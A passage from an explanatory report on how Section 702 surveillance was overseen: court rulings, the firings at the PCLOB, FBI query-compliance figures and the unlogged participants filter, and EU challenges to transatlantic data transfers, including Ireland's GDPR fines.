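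The Hasbajrami ruling also has little support from other courts, and a critique published by Lawfare stressed that it "stands alone". In 2024 the surveillance court held the opposite, that such searches need no warrant. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the two lines of cases could coexist awkwardly if the Second Circuit upholds the ruling. The surveillance court would still permit warrantless searches, while trial courts in the Second Circuit could exclude the evidence those searches produced.

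Privacy groups have treated the ruling as support for a warrant requirement, which Congress has repeatedly debated. The Intercept (2025) noted that Kash Patel, then Trump's nominee to run the FBI, had called for "major reform" of Section 702. But at his confirmation hearing, Patel told senators that having to get a warrant in real time was incompatible with protecting Americans. The Second Circuit heard the new appeal on 28 April 2026 (ACLU, 2026) and does not appear to have ruled since.

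### The oversight board

PCLOB had access to classified records and could publish what it learned, a combination that the courts and Congress mostly lacked. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* describes the board's job as analyzing the executive branch's counterterrorism actions and reporting on them. The board could not order an agency to do anything, so its influence depended on whether people with power heeded its reports.

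Officials did listen to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2014, when President Obama narrowed the phone-records program in the same month that the board called it unlawful. Judge Gerard Lynch later drew on the board's work. But PRISM was already more than six years old in 2014. Congress had made the board independent in 2007, but it had no members until 2012 and no chair until May 2013. It also lacked the three members it needed for a quorum for most of 2017 and 2018. In 2023, its three Democrats wanted to require the surveillance court's approval for searches for Americans' communications, and its two Republicans disagreed.

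On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, the White House emailed the board's Democratic members asking them to resign within two days. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused and were fired. Sharon Bradford Franklin, the third Democrat, was also fired but did not join their lawsuit over the firings. The firings left Williams as the board's only member.

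Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) notes that the law gave board members six-year terms but did not expressly stop a president from firing them. Judge Reggie Walton nevertheless ruled for LeBlanc and Felten in May 2025. Walton had dealt with the NSA's phone-record violations as a surveillance court judge in 2009. He reasoned that if the president could fire members at will, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they were meant to oversee (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

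The members returned to work only briefly, if at all. In July, the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended Walton's order while the government appealed. In October, it postponed the case until the Supreme Court decided whether Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Trump's firings at independent agencies other than the Federal Reserve (Viviani, *Supreme Court upholds Trump's firings of the heads of independent federal agencies*, 2026). That probably makes the board members' case much harder, though they can still argue that a body that only investigates and advises differs from one that regulates companies. The appeal seems to have been open in mid-November, when Hannah James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties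 Watchdog* (2026) urged the court to side with them.

The board still published a staff report on Section 702 without a quorum to vote on it. The report came out on 2 April 2026, less than three weeks before the law was due to expire, and concluded that the country was safer with the program. Wyden told Nextgov that "no one should fall for it" (*Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026), and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called it a solo publication by Williams. A spokesperson replied that the board had adopted rules for such reports in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. The board also had a quorum when it approved this project in December 2024.

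The procedural defense seems sound, and the report's main finding, that the FBI was following its search rules much better, matches what the surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2025. But the report can't provide the disagreement that made the 2023 report useful. Even PCLOB also depended partly on the government's reports about itself. For example, Congress widened the range of companies that the government could compel to help in 2024, and the report's summary relays what the government told PCLOB about whether officials were using that power as narrowly as they had promised.

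### Why the violations kept coming

Berman argues that frequent violations are inevitable under this kind of regulation, even when everyone means well. She draws on constitutional theory, which distinguishes what a right means from the rules courts use to protect it. A rule can protect less than the right requires, and she thinks surveillance rules almost always will, for reasons inherent in surveillance work.

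Intelligence officers' job is to prevent attacks, so they naturally give security more weight than privacy. Secrecy removes the public pressure that might correct this, and usually nobody is present to argue for privacy. Violations are also hard to find. For many kinds of decisions, auditors check only a sample, and when Berman was writing, some FBI offices could go two years between reviews of their searches. In several cases, the agencies had misunderstood their own equipment. The rules are complicated, and breaking them rarely has consequences, so little deters an agency from going right up to the limit.

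She proposes making surveillance procedures stricter than the Constitution requires, because if they are set exactly at the constitutional minimum, every mistake violates the Constitution. She compares this with the warnings that American police must give before questioning a suspect in custody. The Constitution forbids only coerced confessions, but judges found coercion so hard to identify afterwards that in 1966 the Supreme Court excluded any confession made without a warning. The rule excludes some voluntary confessions, but police can easily follow it and courts can easily check that they did.

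Berman claims only that violations are inevitable under the existing model, though "inevitable" may be too strong. No large organization follows complicated rules perfectly, so some violations would occur under any design, and the agencies' error rates in choosing targets are very low. FBI searches also improved sharply after the FBI and Congress tightened the rules, but those changes altered the model and included some of the extra procedural checks she favors. A better objection is that a buffer that keeps agents well away from illegal searches will also stop some useful legal ones.

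Margo Schlanger, a law professor who had run the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, argues in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2015) that the agencies came to treat following the law as the same thing as protecting liberty. In her view, perfect compliance would not fix this problem. She calls it "intelligence legalism", a system of detailed rules with the force of law, some enforcement by a court, and a great deal of power for lawyers. Lawyers are good at saying whether the agency *may* do something, but few people in this system had the job of asking whether it *should*.

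The distinction matters because the law permits so much. It gives little protection to foreigners abroad, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. An agency can obey every rule and still intrude on people's privacy for very little benefit. Schlanger also thinks legalism weakens political pressure for reform, since officials can answer critics by pointing to lawyers, audits and court approval. The NSA set up a compliance office in 2009 but had no civil liberties and privacy officer until early 2014, after the leaks.

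The phone-records program fits her account well. For years, lawyers and judges worked on who could search the records and how. The compliance system was not designed to assess whether the program was useful, though doing so required no legal theory. When PCLOB assessed this, it found no counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

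Schlanger accepts that legalism brought real benefits, and she does not want less law. She proposes adding officials to argue for civil liberties inside the agencies. Such officials may not achieve much, because they work for the people they are supposed to challenge.

### What internal reviewers caught

Defenders of the system can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that overlapping reviewers inside the executive branch found most of the violations we know about. Justice Department lawyers noticed the improper phone-record searches in January 2009 and reported them to the court. The government itself disclosed the upstream bundles. Justice Department audits uncovered many of the FBI's improper searches.

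The FBI now has more layers of review than it did then. PCLOB's staff count three checks on every US-person query, one before the search and two after. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, the Justice Department also conducts weekly audits, and field office leaders' bonuses and promotions depend partly on compliance. An agency that wanted to hide everything would not build these checks, and outsiders could not easily replace them because few have the clearances or technical knowledge.

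The reply is weaker evidence of how well the system worked. Insiders were almost the only people who could look for violations, so they would have found most of the known ones whether they caught nearly every violation or only a few. Insiders also took years to report both the improper phone-record searches and the upstream problem.

Internal reviewers also checked conduct against the government's own reading of the law, so they were poorly placed to notice when that reading was wrong. The secret reading of "relevant" lasted until Snowden leaked a phone-records order and people outside the system could challenge it.

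## What happened when the rules on searching Americans' messages were tightened?

Enforcement of the rule on the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data is the best measured in surveillance law. Agents broke the rule on a large scale from about 2016 to 2021. The FBI then changed its software and required lawyers to approve searches in advance, Congress put most of the changes into law in 2024, and the share of searches in which auditors found a violation fell to about 1.4 percent. But the auditors could check only the searches that the FBI logged. In August 2024 they learned that an FBI tool had been running searches without logging them, and in March 2026 the surveillance court objected to similar tools in an opinion the government has kept secret.

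### The violations of 2016 to 2021

Agents could search the data only for foreign intelligence or, until 2024, evidence of a crime. They also needed specific facts suggesting that a search would find such information, and had to choose search terms narrow enough not to bring up much else.

For several years, Justice Department lawyers who audited the searches found few serious problems. Violations began to climb in about 2016, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered. The auditors attributed many of them to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the test for when a search was allowed. Some agents vetted people by searching for anything damaging in the data, without a specific reason to expect it about any one of them. The FBI's "batch job" tool multiplied such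 mistakes because it let an agent run a long list of names under a single justification.

In October 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's search rules, as agents were applying them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It noted that the FBI and the Justice Department disagreed on what "reasonably likely" to return foreign intelligence meant. The other three agencies with access to the data made their staff write down why they were searching for an American. The FBI did not, so its auditors had little to check. Outside lawyers advising the court proposed requiring agents to write down a reason before seeing the results, and the court favored the proposal.

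The FBI adopted a weak version of the tighter rules in 2019. Agents could pick their reason for a search from a menu of common ones, such as that the person was the subject of an investigation.

The violations continued. In 2020 and 2021 the auditors reported that agents had run a batch search on people arrested in connection with the protests and unrest of summer 2020. Agents had also searched for suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, for members of Congress, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In each case they lacked specific facts suggesting that they would find what they were allowed to look for. Agents also mislabeled more than 60,000 searches in 2021, over 90 percent of them by failing to mark an American's name or number as American.

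Many other violations were accidents. The FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the agent opted out. The designers had chosen this default so that agents would not miss a threat, but an agent checking a name across several databases could search intercepted messages without knowing it.

By September 2021 the surveillance court was calling the problems "substantial and persistent". It also called the FBI's reading of the test "unreasonably lenient" and doubted that picking a reason from a menu amounted to a written statement of facts. So part of the trouble was that, three years after the court first complained, the FBI and the lawyers auditing it were still interpreting the rule differently.

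### The court order that the FBI never requested

In 2018 Congress also restricted the FBI's use of searches made purely for evidence of an ordinary crime. If an agent ran such a search using an American's name or number, in an open criminal investigation unrelated to national security, the FBI needed an order from the surveillance court before it could read the messages that came up, except in an emergency. PCLOB's staff note that by September 2023 the FBI had never asked for one.

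This doesn't prove that agents were ignoring the rule all that time. The rule covered a narrow set of searches and didn't apply if an agent was also hoping to find foreign intelligence. But the government had reported a handful of cases in which the FBI needed an order and didn't seek one. The Justice Department also told the court that over one three-month period agents had run no searches about Americans purely to find evidence of a crime, and the court replied that this "strains credulity".

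The requirement relied on agents to record their own motives accurately and then volunteer for extra work. Outsiders could rarely tell when an agent should have done so. In 2024 Congress replaced the requirement with a ban on nearly all such searches. The FBI's software now blocks a search if the agent selects finding evidence of a crime as its only purpose.

The ban has exceptions for threats to life and for evidence that the government must preserve or hand over in court cases. The FBI ran 1,081 searches for Americans under these exceptions in 2025, up from 114 the year before. The 2025 figure may count some searches more than once, and the FBI cited a greater need to hand over evidence that year. The Justice Department has reported no improper searches of this kind since the ban.

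### The new default

In the summer of 2021, on instructions from Justice Department leaders, the FBI changed its main search systems so that searches no longer included Section 702 data unless the agent chose to include it. The FBI also required a lawyer's approval for any batch of 100 or more searches. That autumn, it replaced the menu of reasons with a box in which agents had to explain the facts in their own words. In March 2022, it began requiring senior approval for searches involving politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects.

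The FBI counted 3,171,012 US-person queries between January and June 2021 and 223,041 over the next six months, a drop of 93 percent. PCLOB's staff, who give these figures, warn that the new default does not explain the whole drop. Almost all of the searches in the first half came from several huge batches run by one user, who was looking for possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat to critical infrastructure. The approval rule for batches also began at about the same time as the new default. Data on searches for foreigners might have helped to separate these causes, but the FBI told PCLOB that it could not reconstruct that data because it had shut down a critical system and lost staff.

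ODNI's yearly totals allow a better comparison. They count each search term only once, which is probably why the figure for 2021 is lower than the two half-year counts combined.

| Twelve months ending in November | FBI US-person queries |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The total fell by 86 percent from 2020 to 2022, a comparison that leaves out 2021, the year of the giant batches. This is good evidence that the changes made in 2021 had a large combined effect, though it can't show which change had the largest. The inspector general says the new default had a "major impact" because it ended most of the accidental searches.

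The remaining searches also seem to have been better justified. The share that failed the basic test in the auditors' reviews fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and then to less than 1 percent in the year after April 2024. PCLOB's staff advise caution in comparing these figures, because before 2024 the auditors sampled only some field offices and a single person could distort the result. For example, between December 2023 and May 2024, one analyst's misunderstanding raised the FBI's overall error rate from 1.61 to 5.29 percent. But the improvement since 2021 looks too large to be caused by sampling, and the surveillance court thought in 2023 that the FBI was applying the test better.

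The FBI had to correct some of its first changes. Until September 2023, its software prompted staff for a written reason after a search had run but before they opened the messages, and auditors found several cases in which staff had reached the messages without entering one. The FBI then moved the prompt to before the search, so staff could no longer skip it this way. In the same month, it extended the approval rule to batches of any size. Auditors had found tens of thousands of improper searches in batches from 2019 through 2021, but by October 2025 they had found only two since the rule was extended that failed the basic test.

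### The 2024 law and the 98.5 percent

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 turned many of these policies into law and added new ones. It required an FBI supervisor or lawyer to approve every US-person query in advance, unless someone's life or safety was at risk. The FBI chose to let only lawyers give this approval. The Justice Department had to audit every US-person query within 180 days. The Act also barred political appointees from taking part in approving sensitive or batch queries, and required the FBI to notify congressional leaders if it searched for a member of Congress.

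From April to November 2024, according to PCLOB's staff, 98.5 percent of the FBI's US-person queries complied with the rules. The inspector general found nearly the same rate for the law's full first year, in which the auditors faulted 127 of 9,089 queries. (That count includes repeated searches, so it is higher than ODNI's totals.)

Most of the faults were minor. In 37 cases the agent mistyped a search term, and in 13 the agent searched more broadly than the lawyer had approved. Another 49 searches lacked a lawyer's approval, and almost half of those came in the first two months, when the requirement was new. Only 18 involved an agent without enough facts to justify the search, the kind of violation that had alarmed the court in 2018. The inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer seemed to be committing the "widespread" violations of a few years earlier.

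That conclusion seems right for the searches the auditors saw. But the auditors had no direct access to the FBI's search systems and worked from weekly logs that the FBI sent them. The inspector general relied on their judgments without rechecking individual searches. The auditors reviewed every search that agents had labeled as a US-person query, but only samples of the others. In samples of about 11,000 searches labeled as foreign, 66 were for Americans. That is only 0.6 percent, but the total number of mislabeled searches depends on how many searches the FBI labels as foreign.

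The FBI rarely punished anyone. It introduced disciplinary procedures in June 2023 and had ruled on more than 800 cases under them by November 2024. It found six employees negligent and suspended their access to the data until they completed more training. It referred one other employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. Since so many of the violations were typing errors, a low number of penalties is roughly what a fair process would produce.

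The FBI's handling of its most sensitive searches is harder to judge because it keeps no record of the requests it refuses. The deputy director must personally approve searches for politicians and journalists. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the inspector general that he had turned down several requests, some because of "optics" and some because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. Without records, the inspector general could not confirm this. The inspector general recommended recording refusals and suggested that a spreadsheet would do, but the FBI declined, saying that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy.

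Sensitive searches, a category that includes religious organizations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told PCLOB that it had not formally studied the reasons for the increase, but cited "significant operational need" and said that staff had become more familiar with the rules. In a letter to other senators, Wyden (2026) wrote that the FBI had "refused to explain why". More searches do not mean more violations, but the FBI's answer was vague for a category that covers the president's political opponents. Total US-person queries rose by about a third in 2025, which ODNI described as a slight increase.

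The improvement may also not last. The inspector general had only one year of results under the new law and would not say that the problem was over. The requirement that the Justice Department audit every search ran only until April 2026, though the inspector general urged the department to continue the audits. The FBI's own audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and its head resigned in April 2025 after learning that the FBI was eliminating the position.

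### Searches that agents may have avoided

The FBI's US-person queries fell by 90 percent between 2023 and 2024. In April 2024, when the fall was already steep, the surveillance court called it "striking" and took it as a sign that the FBI was intruding less on Americans' privacy. Several FBI and Justice Department officials worried that agents were skipping searches they should run and might miss a threat.

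The officials told the inspector general that agents had to write a justification and fill out a long form, and that auditors sometimes asked questions weeks or months later. A mistake could also lead to a disciplinary review that left the agent's case unresolved for months. Staff called the consequences of a bad search "FISA jail". Approval for sensitive searches could take weeks or months. Since many searches return nothing, an agent could easily decide that one was not worth the trouble.

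There is little evidence that the tighter rules made people reluctant to run searches. None of the people the inspector general interviewed who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, only that they had heard of colleagues who were. Since June 2023, at least one midsize field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches, including those for foreigners. Staff there said that the lawyers could handle the work and that agents appreciated the "top cover" the process gave them.

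PCLOB's staff took the worry seriously and passed on anecdotal evidence from the Justice Department that some FBI staff may be reading through messages by hand to avoid running a search. If so, the rules have partly backfired, because an agent who reads a target's whole inbox sees more of Americans' mail than one who searches it for a single name.

The search totals don't show whether the searches agents skipped were pointless or useful. To find out, someone would have to review past investigations for searches that agents should have run. By early 2026, neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had systematically studied why the number of searches fell.

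### The participants filter

The total of 5,518 for 2024 also left out an unknown number of searches. Since 2014 the FBI's main search system had included a tool called the participants filter. After running a search, an agent could open a list of the people who had been in contact with a target, pick one, and read that person's messages.

Suppose the FBI was investigating the arms broker from the earlier example. An agent could search for the broker's email address without a lawyer's approval because the broker was a foreigner. The agent could then use a filter to select the American dentist who had written about buying a boat from the list of the broker's contacts, and read those emails. The filter required no written reason or lawyer's approval and kept no record. Searching for the dentist's address directly would have required both, and the search would have appeared in the auditors'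 logs.

Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter in August 2024, during a review of a field office. They alerted the surveillance court, and in February 2025 they concluded that each use of the filter was a query and had the FBI switch it off. The FBI later rebuilt the filter to log each use and include the normal questions, then turned it back on.

Since 2018, Congress had required the FBI to record every US-person query. The FBI had not been counting uses of the filter as queries, and its software followed that narrower interpretation. An agent using the filter probably did not know that a rule applied, and the auditors could not have found the problem in the logs.

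PCLOB's staff judged that the privacy risk was probably "minimal", because the filter almost always showed an agent part of what the original search had already returned. The Justice Department similarly thought that most uses, though not necessarily all, would have passed the basic test. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that wants a warrant requirement, was much more critical. Its briefing *FISA Section 702* (2026) called the true number of US-person queries in 2024 "unknown and likely unknowable" and argued that no one should take the reported improvement in compliance at face value.

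These views conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. PCLOB's staff looked at how much more an agent could see by using the filter, which is very little. The Brennan Center asked how often agents singled out Americans, which nobody can know because the system never recorded it.

PCLOB's reassurance is also weaker than it looks. Every US-person query retrieves only messages the government already holds, but Congress still restricted these queries because an agent who picks out one American's correspondence intrudes on that person. The filter let agents do this without any of the checks Congress had required.

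### How much unlogged searches could matter

Leaving out noncompliant searches can greatly inflate the compliance rate. If 98.5 percent of the 5,518 queries logged in 2024 followed the rules, about 5,435 were compliant. (The 98.5 percent and 5,518 figures cover different periods and count repeated searches differently, so this is only an illustration.) If agents also used the filter to run 1,000 searches for Americans, all without the required approval or written reason, the compliance rate would be 5,435 out of 6,518, or about 83 percent. With 5,518 such searches, one for every logged query, it would be about 49 percent.

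No one knows whether the real number of unlogged searches was ten or ten thousand. The example also measures only whether agents took the required steps, and an agent who skips them can still have a good reason to search. In the law's first year, 99.3 percent of logged queries passed the basic test. If 950 of the 1,000 hypothetical unlogged searches had also passed, the combined rate would be 98.6 percent, almost unchanged.

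So the filter is only weak evidence that agents were searching messages without good reason. It is a much stronger reason to doubt that the 98.5 percent figure proves the FBI was obeying the 2024 law, because the figure leaves out the searches most likely to have broken it.

### The secret opinion of March 2026

The surveillance court still objected to how Americans' messages were searched after the participants filter was rebuilt. On 17 March 2026 it approved another year of collection but objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. VPNLab's *Senators* (2026) relays this account from WIRED. In its talking points for Congress, the Trump administration said that the agencies had to "re-engineer the filter tools" to comply with the rules on searches for Americans, according to a New York Times report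 quoted by The American Prospect (2026).

The Brennan Center, citing press reports, adds that the FBI, the NSA and the CIA were all using such tools, and that the Justice Department seemed to have approved the FBI's this time. If so, the department's lawyers caught the first filter but later accepted a similar one, and the count of 7,413 searches for 2025 is also too low.

The public cannot check any of this, because the government has not released the opinion. The government is supposed to publish the surveillance court's significant opinions within 180 days. It met that deadline in 2025, when ODNI (2025) published the 18 March opinion after 178 days, but it missed the 13 September deadline for the 2026 opinion.

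Senators had wanted the opinion much sooner, because they were about to vote on renewing Section 702. Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, called for its release by 15 May, but according to Wyden the administration refused. Wyden wrote in June that the opinion described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. He has criticized these searches for more than a decade, so his description may be harsher than the court's. In October he and Senator Adam Schiff demanded to be told by 6 November which officials were responsible for the delay.

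On 24 November EPIC, a privacy group, sued ODNI for the opinion, and there was no sign of its release by early December. Section 702 lapsed in June, so EPIC describes the court's March order as the only legal document allowing the program to continue. Even if the government publishes the opinion, the number of unlogged searches may remain unknown, because the tools apparently did not keep the records needed to count them.

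## How well did European privacy law work against American agencies and companies?

American law gave foreigners almost no rights they could enforce against PRISM, but European law gave them a claim against the companies that supplied it with data. European judges twice struck down agreements that let companies send personal data to the United States, but the transfers continued and the number of surveillance targets kept growing. Ireland's regulator, which handles most cases against large American technology companies, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected about €20 million. The best evidence that the law changed anything is that ordinary firms began to store less data.

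### A complaint about Facebook

On 25 June 2013, less than three weeks after the first PRISM stories, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner about Facebook. The company served its European users through an Irish subsidiary, which sent their data to servers in the United States. European law had banned such transfers since 1995 unless the destination protected the data adequately. Schrems argued that Snowden's leaks showed the United States did not.

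European courts had no authority over the NSA, but Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner could order Facebook's Irish subsidiary to stop exporting the data that the NSA wanted. Maximillian Schrems asked him to do so, and he rejected the complaint as unfounded. The Court of Justice of the European Union's later judgment, *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), gives his reasons. He saw no evidence that the NSA had looked at Schrems's own data, much the same objection that had defeated the *Amnesty* plaintiffs in Washington in February 2013. He also thought that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had already settled the matter in 2000 by approving a data-transfer scheme called Safe Harbour.

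Under Safe Harbour, American companies certified to the US Commerce Department that they followed a set of privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could act against companies that broke this promise. There were 3,246 companies in the scheme by September 2013. In November, the European Commission found that a significant number of them did not fully comply, and that every company in PRISM appeared to be certified.

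Schrems sued the commissioner in Ireland, and the Irish High Court referred the case to the EU's highest court, which struck down Safe Harbour on 6 October 2015. The Safe Harbour principles bound only companies, which had to disregard them whenever American national security law required it. This was a coverage gap, because an email provider that obeyed a PRISM directive broke no Safe Harbour rule. The judges accepted self-certification in principle, but said its reliability depended on someone being able to detect violations and punish them "in practice".

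The judges also rejected the commissioner's first reason, holding that Schrems did not have to show that surveillance had harmed him, because exposing his data to it already interfered with his rights. They required a foreign country's protection to be "essentially equivalent" to Europe's, which they thought impossible where the authorities had general access to the content of messages or people had no legal remedy.

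The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. The judges annulled the Commission's decision because the Commission had never properly found that American law gave the required protection, and they did not examine American law themselves. They relied on the Commission and the Irish High Court, which had written of "indiscriminate surveillance", for their account of the surveillance. That phrase describes PRISM poorly, but the complaint that foreigners had no remedy was accurate.

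### The second ruling

In July 2016 the Commission approved a replacement called Privacy Shield. It kept self-certification and added an ombudsperson in the US State Department, to whom Europeans could complain about surveillance. The court annulled this agreement too, on 16 July 2020, and this time it examined the surveillance rules. The judges wrote that Section 702 "does not indicate any limitations on the power it confers", in a passage reproduced by Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-311/18* (2020) also found that Europeans had no rights they could enforce in an American court, and that nothing guaranteed the ombudsperson's independence or power to bind the intelligence agencies.

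The remark about limitations was harsh, given the yearly certifications. James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the surveillance court, defended the court at a privacy conference in March 2026. *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026) reports his estimate that the judges require changes to about a fifth of applications. But he was talking mainly about applications to monitor particular people, which the government did not need under Section 702.

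The court left companies one other way to transfer data: standard contractual clauses, a template contract in which the sender and the recipient promise to protect the data. Because a contract cannot bind the NSA, the judges required the sender to check beforehand whether the law of the destination would let the recipient keep its promises. If it would not, the sender had to stop the transfer, and if the sender went ahead anyway, the regulator had to intervene.

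Facebook had been using these clauses since the 2015 ruling, so it was the first to judge whether American surveillance law made its own transfers illegal. It had a strong commercial incentive to conclude that they were legal.

### What Washington changed

The United States responded in October 2022, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14086. The order required the agencies to limit surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate to a set of listed objectives. It also required them to store and share foreigners' data under some of the same limits that already applied to Americans' data.

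The order also let Europeans complain through a national regulator to a civil liberties officer in the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and then appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court inside the Justice Department. Unlike the *Amnesty* plaintiffs, they did not have to prove that anyone had collected their data. But they would receive a standard reply that neither confirmed nor denied surveillance.

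The Commission accepted these changes and approved a third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023. More than 3,700 organizations had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

European judges had thus obtained a protection for foreigners that neither Congress nor American courts had given them. It is unclear whether the order changed what the NSA collects. The order did not shrink the Section 702 program, as the number of targets was still rising in 2025. That rise does not prove that the order failed, because every target may have passed the new test of necessity.

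The protections are also easy to remove. The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, points out in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the review court's independence depends on an executive order, which a president can change at any time.

### The Latombe case

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, to annul the new framework. The court refused on 3 September 2025. The judges found that the rules for appointing and dismissing members of the review court made it independent enough. They also held that agencies did not need approval before collecting data in bulk because review by judges afterwards was sufficient, and they found that the new review court provided it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*.

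The most questionable part of the ruling is that the General Court considered only whether American protection was sufficient when the Commission approved the framework in 2023. EU Law Analysis (2025), a blog by legal scholars, objects that the Court of Justice had previously judged such decisions by the situation at the time of the challenge. The 2015 Schrems judgment supports the objection, since it said that judges must take account of events after a decision's adoption. By September 2025, the Trump administration had taken office, and the American oversight board on which the framework partly relied had lost its quorum.

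Schrems, who was not involved in Latombe's case, called it a "rather narrow challenge" in noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers* and predicted that a broader one would succeed. Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists four grounds. Two concern the review court, including whether a body created by executive order counts as a tribunal established by law. The third concerns bulk collection without prior approval, and the fourth concerns the president's power to add secretly to the list of permitted objectives for bulk collection. The Court of Justice had not ruled by mid-November 2026, so the framework remains "legally untested" there, as Nash put it in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (2025).

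In June 2026, the US Supreme Court created another threat to the framework by upholding the president's power to fire FTC commissioners at will. The European Commission's approval of the framework refers to the independent FTC 259 times, by noyb's count. In July, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, asked the European Commission to review the framework.

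American and European officials told a conference in November that they were not worried. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Commerce Department, said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the agreement, not government access to data.

Klingvall's distinction is sound, but a ruling that presidents may control agencies that Congress made independent gives little reassurance about the independence of a panel inside the Justice Department. Rath (2026) reports in *Datentransfers in die USA* that Schrems announced a new lawsuit soon after the ruling, but Duball found that he had still not filed it by 19 November.

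### Transfers that never stopped

Between July 2000 and July 2023, companies sent data across the Atlantic for about nineteen years under approvals that the court later annulled, fifteen under Safe Harbour and four under Privacy Shield. No general approval was in force for nine months after Safe Harbour ended and for almost three years after Privacy Shield ended, and companies mostly relied on standard clauses during those gaps.

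Some transfers in the gaps were legal. The clauses were valid, but whether a company could rely on them depended on the data and on whether American agencies could demand it. After noyb filed 101 complaints in August 2020, the Austrian and French authorities found that websites using Google's visitor-tracking tool were breaking the transfer rules, but transfers as a whole never stopped.

In November 2013 the Commission concluded that Safe Harbour could not continue as it was, but that revoking it would hurt the companies that used it. The only remedy that matched the violation would have cut off a large part of transatlantic business, so officials were always going to look for a new agreement first.

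### Why the cases go to Ireland

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the 1995 law in May 2018. It let regulators fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. It also created the lead-authority system, in which a company active in several EU countries answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its main European office. For Google, Meta (Facebook's parent company), TikTok and LinkedIn, that country is Ireland.

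Suppose a Facebook user in Vienna complains to the Austrian regulator. The regulator passes the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned. If they object and cannot agree with the Commission, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a binding decision.

The system spares companies from dealing with dozens of regulators that may contradict one another, but it makes everyone in Europe depend on one office in a country whose economy relies heavily on the companies that office regulates. In 2020 Schrems told Computer Weekly (*Schrems v Facebook*) that the Irish regulator was undermining the GDPR by "simply not processing complaints".

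Since then, Ireland has imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, and its total is almost four times that of France, which ranks second, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer*. This is partly because the companies are based there, but other regulators have also pushed Ireland to be tougher. In 2021, the European Data Protection Board made Ireland find more violations by Meta's WhatsApp and impose a much higher fine than it had planned, according to PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs*.

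### Meta's €1.2 billion fine

Schrems's 2013 complaint eventually led to the largest fine. After the 2015 ruling, the Irish regulator asked him to rewrite the complaint, then went to court to test the standard clauses. That case lasted until July 2020, and the regulator opened an inquiry into Facebook's transfers the next month. Its draft decision proposed stopping the transfers but not fining the company. Other regulators objected, and in April 2023 the board told the Irish regulator to impose a fine.

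On 12 May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion. It found that Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States had been unlawful since the 2020 ruling, and gave the company about five months to suspend them. Two months later the European Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework, which gave Meta a new legal basis for the transfers, so it never had to stop them.

Meta appealed, and the fine was still pending in April 2026, according to the Data Protection Commission's published table. Almost thirteen years after the complaint, Schrems had won twice in Europe's highest court, and the regulator had agreed with him about Facebook. Meta had still paid nothing for these violations and had never stopped transferring the data to the United States.

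In April 2025 the regulator fined TikTok €530 million for sending European users' data to China and ordered it to suspend the transfers. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Irish High Court upheld the fine in June 2026 but told the regulator to reconsider the suspension, so those transfers have continued too.

### Fines imposed and fines paid

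Under Irish law, a company does not have to pay a fine until a court confirms it, and the Data Protection Commission cannot collect while an appeal is pending. The commission's table lists 35 fines up to 20 April 2026. Grouping them by recipient shows how much this payment rule matters.

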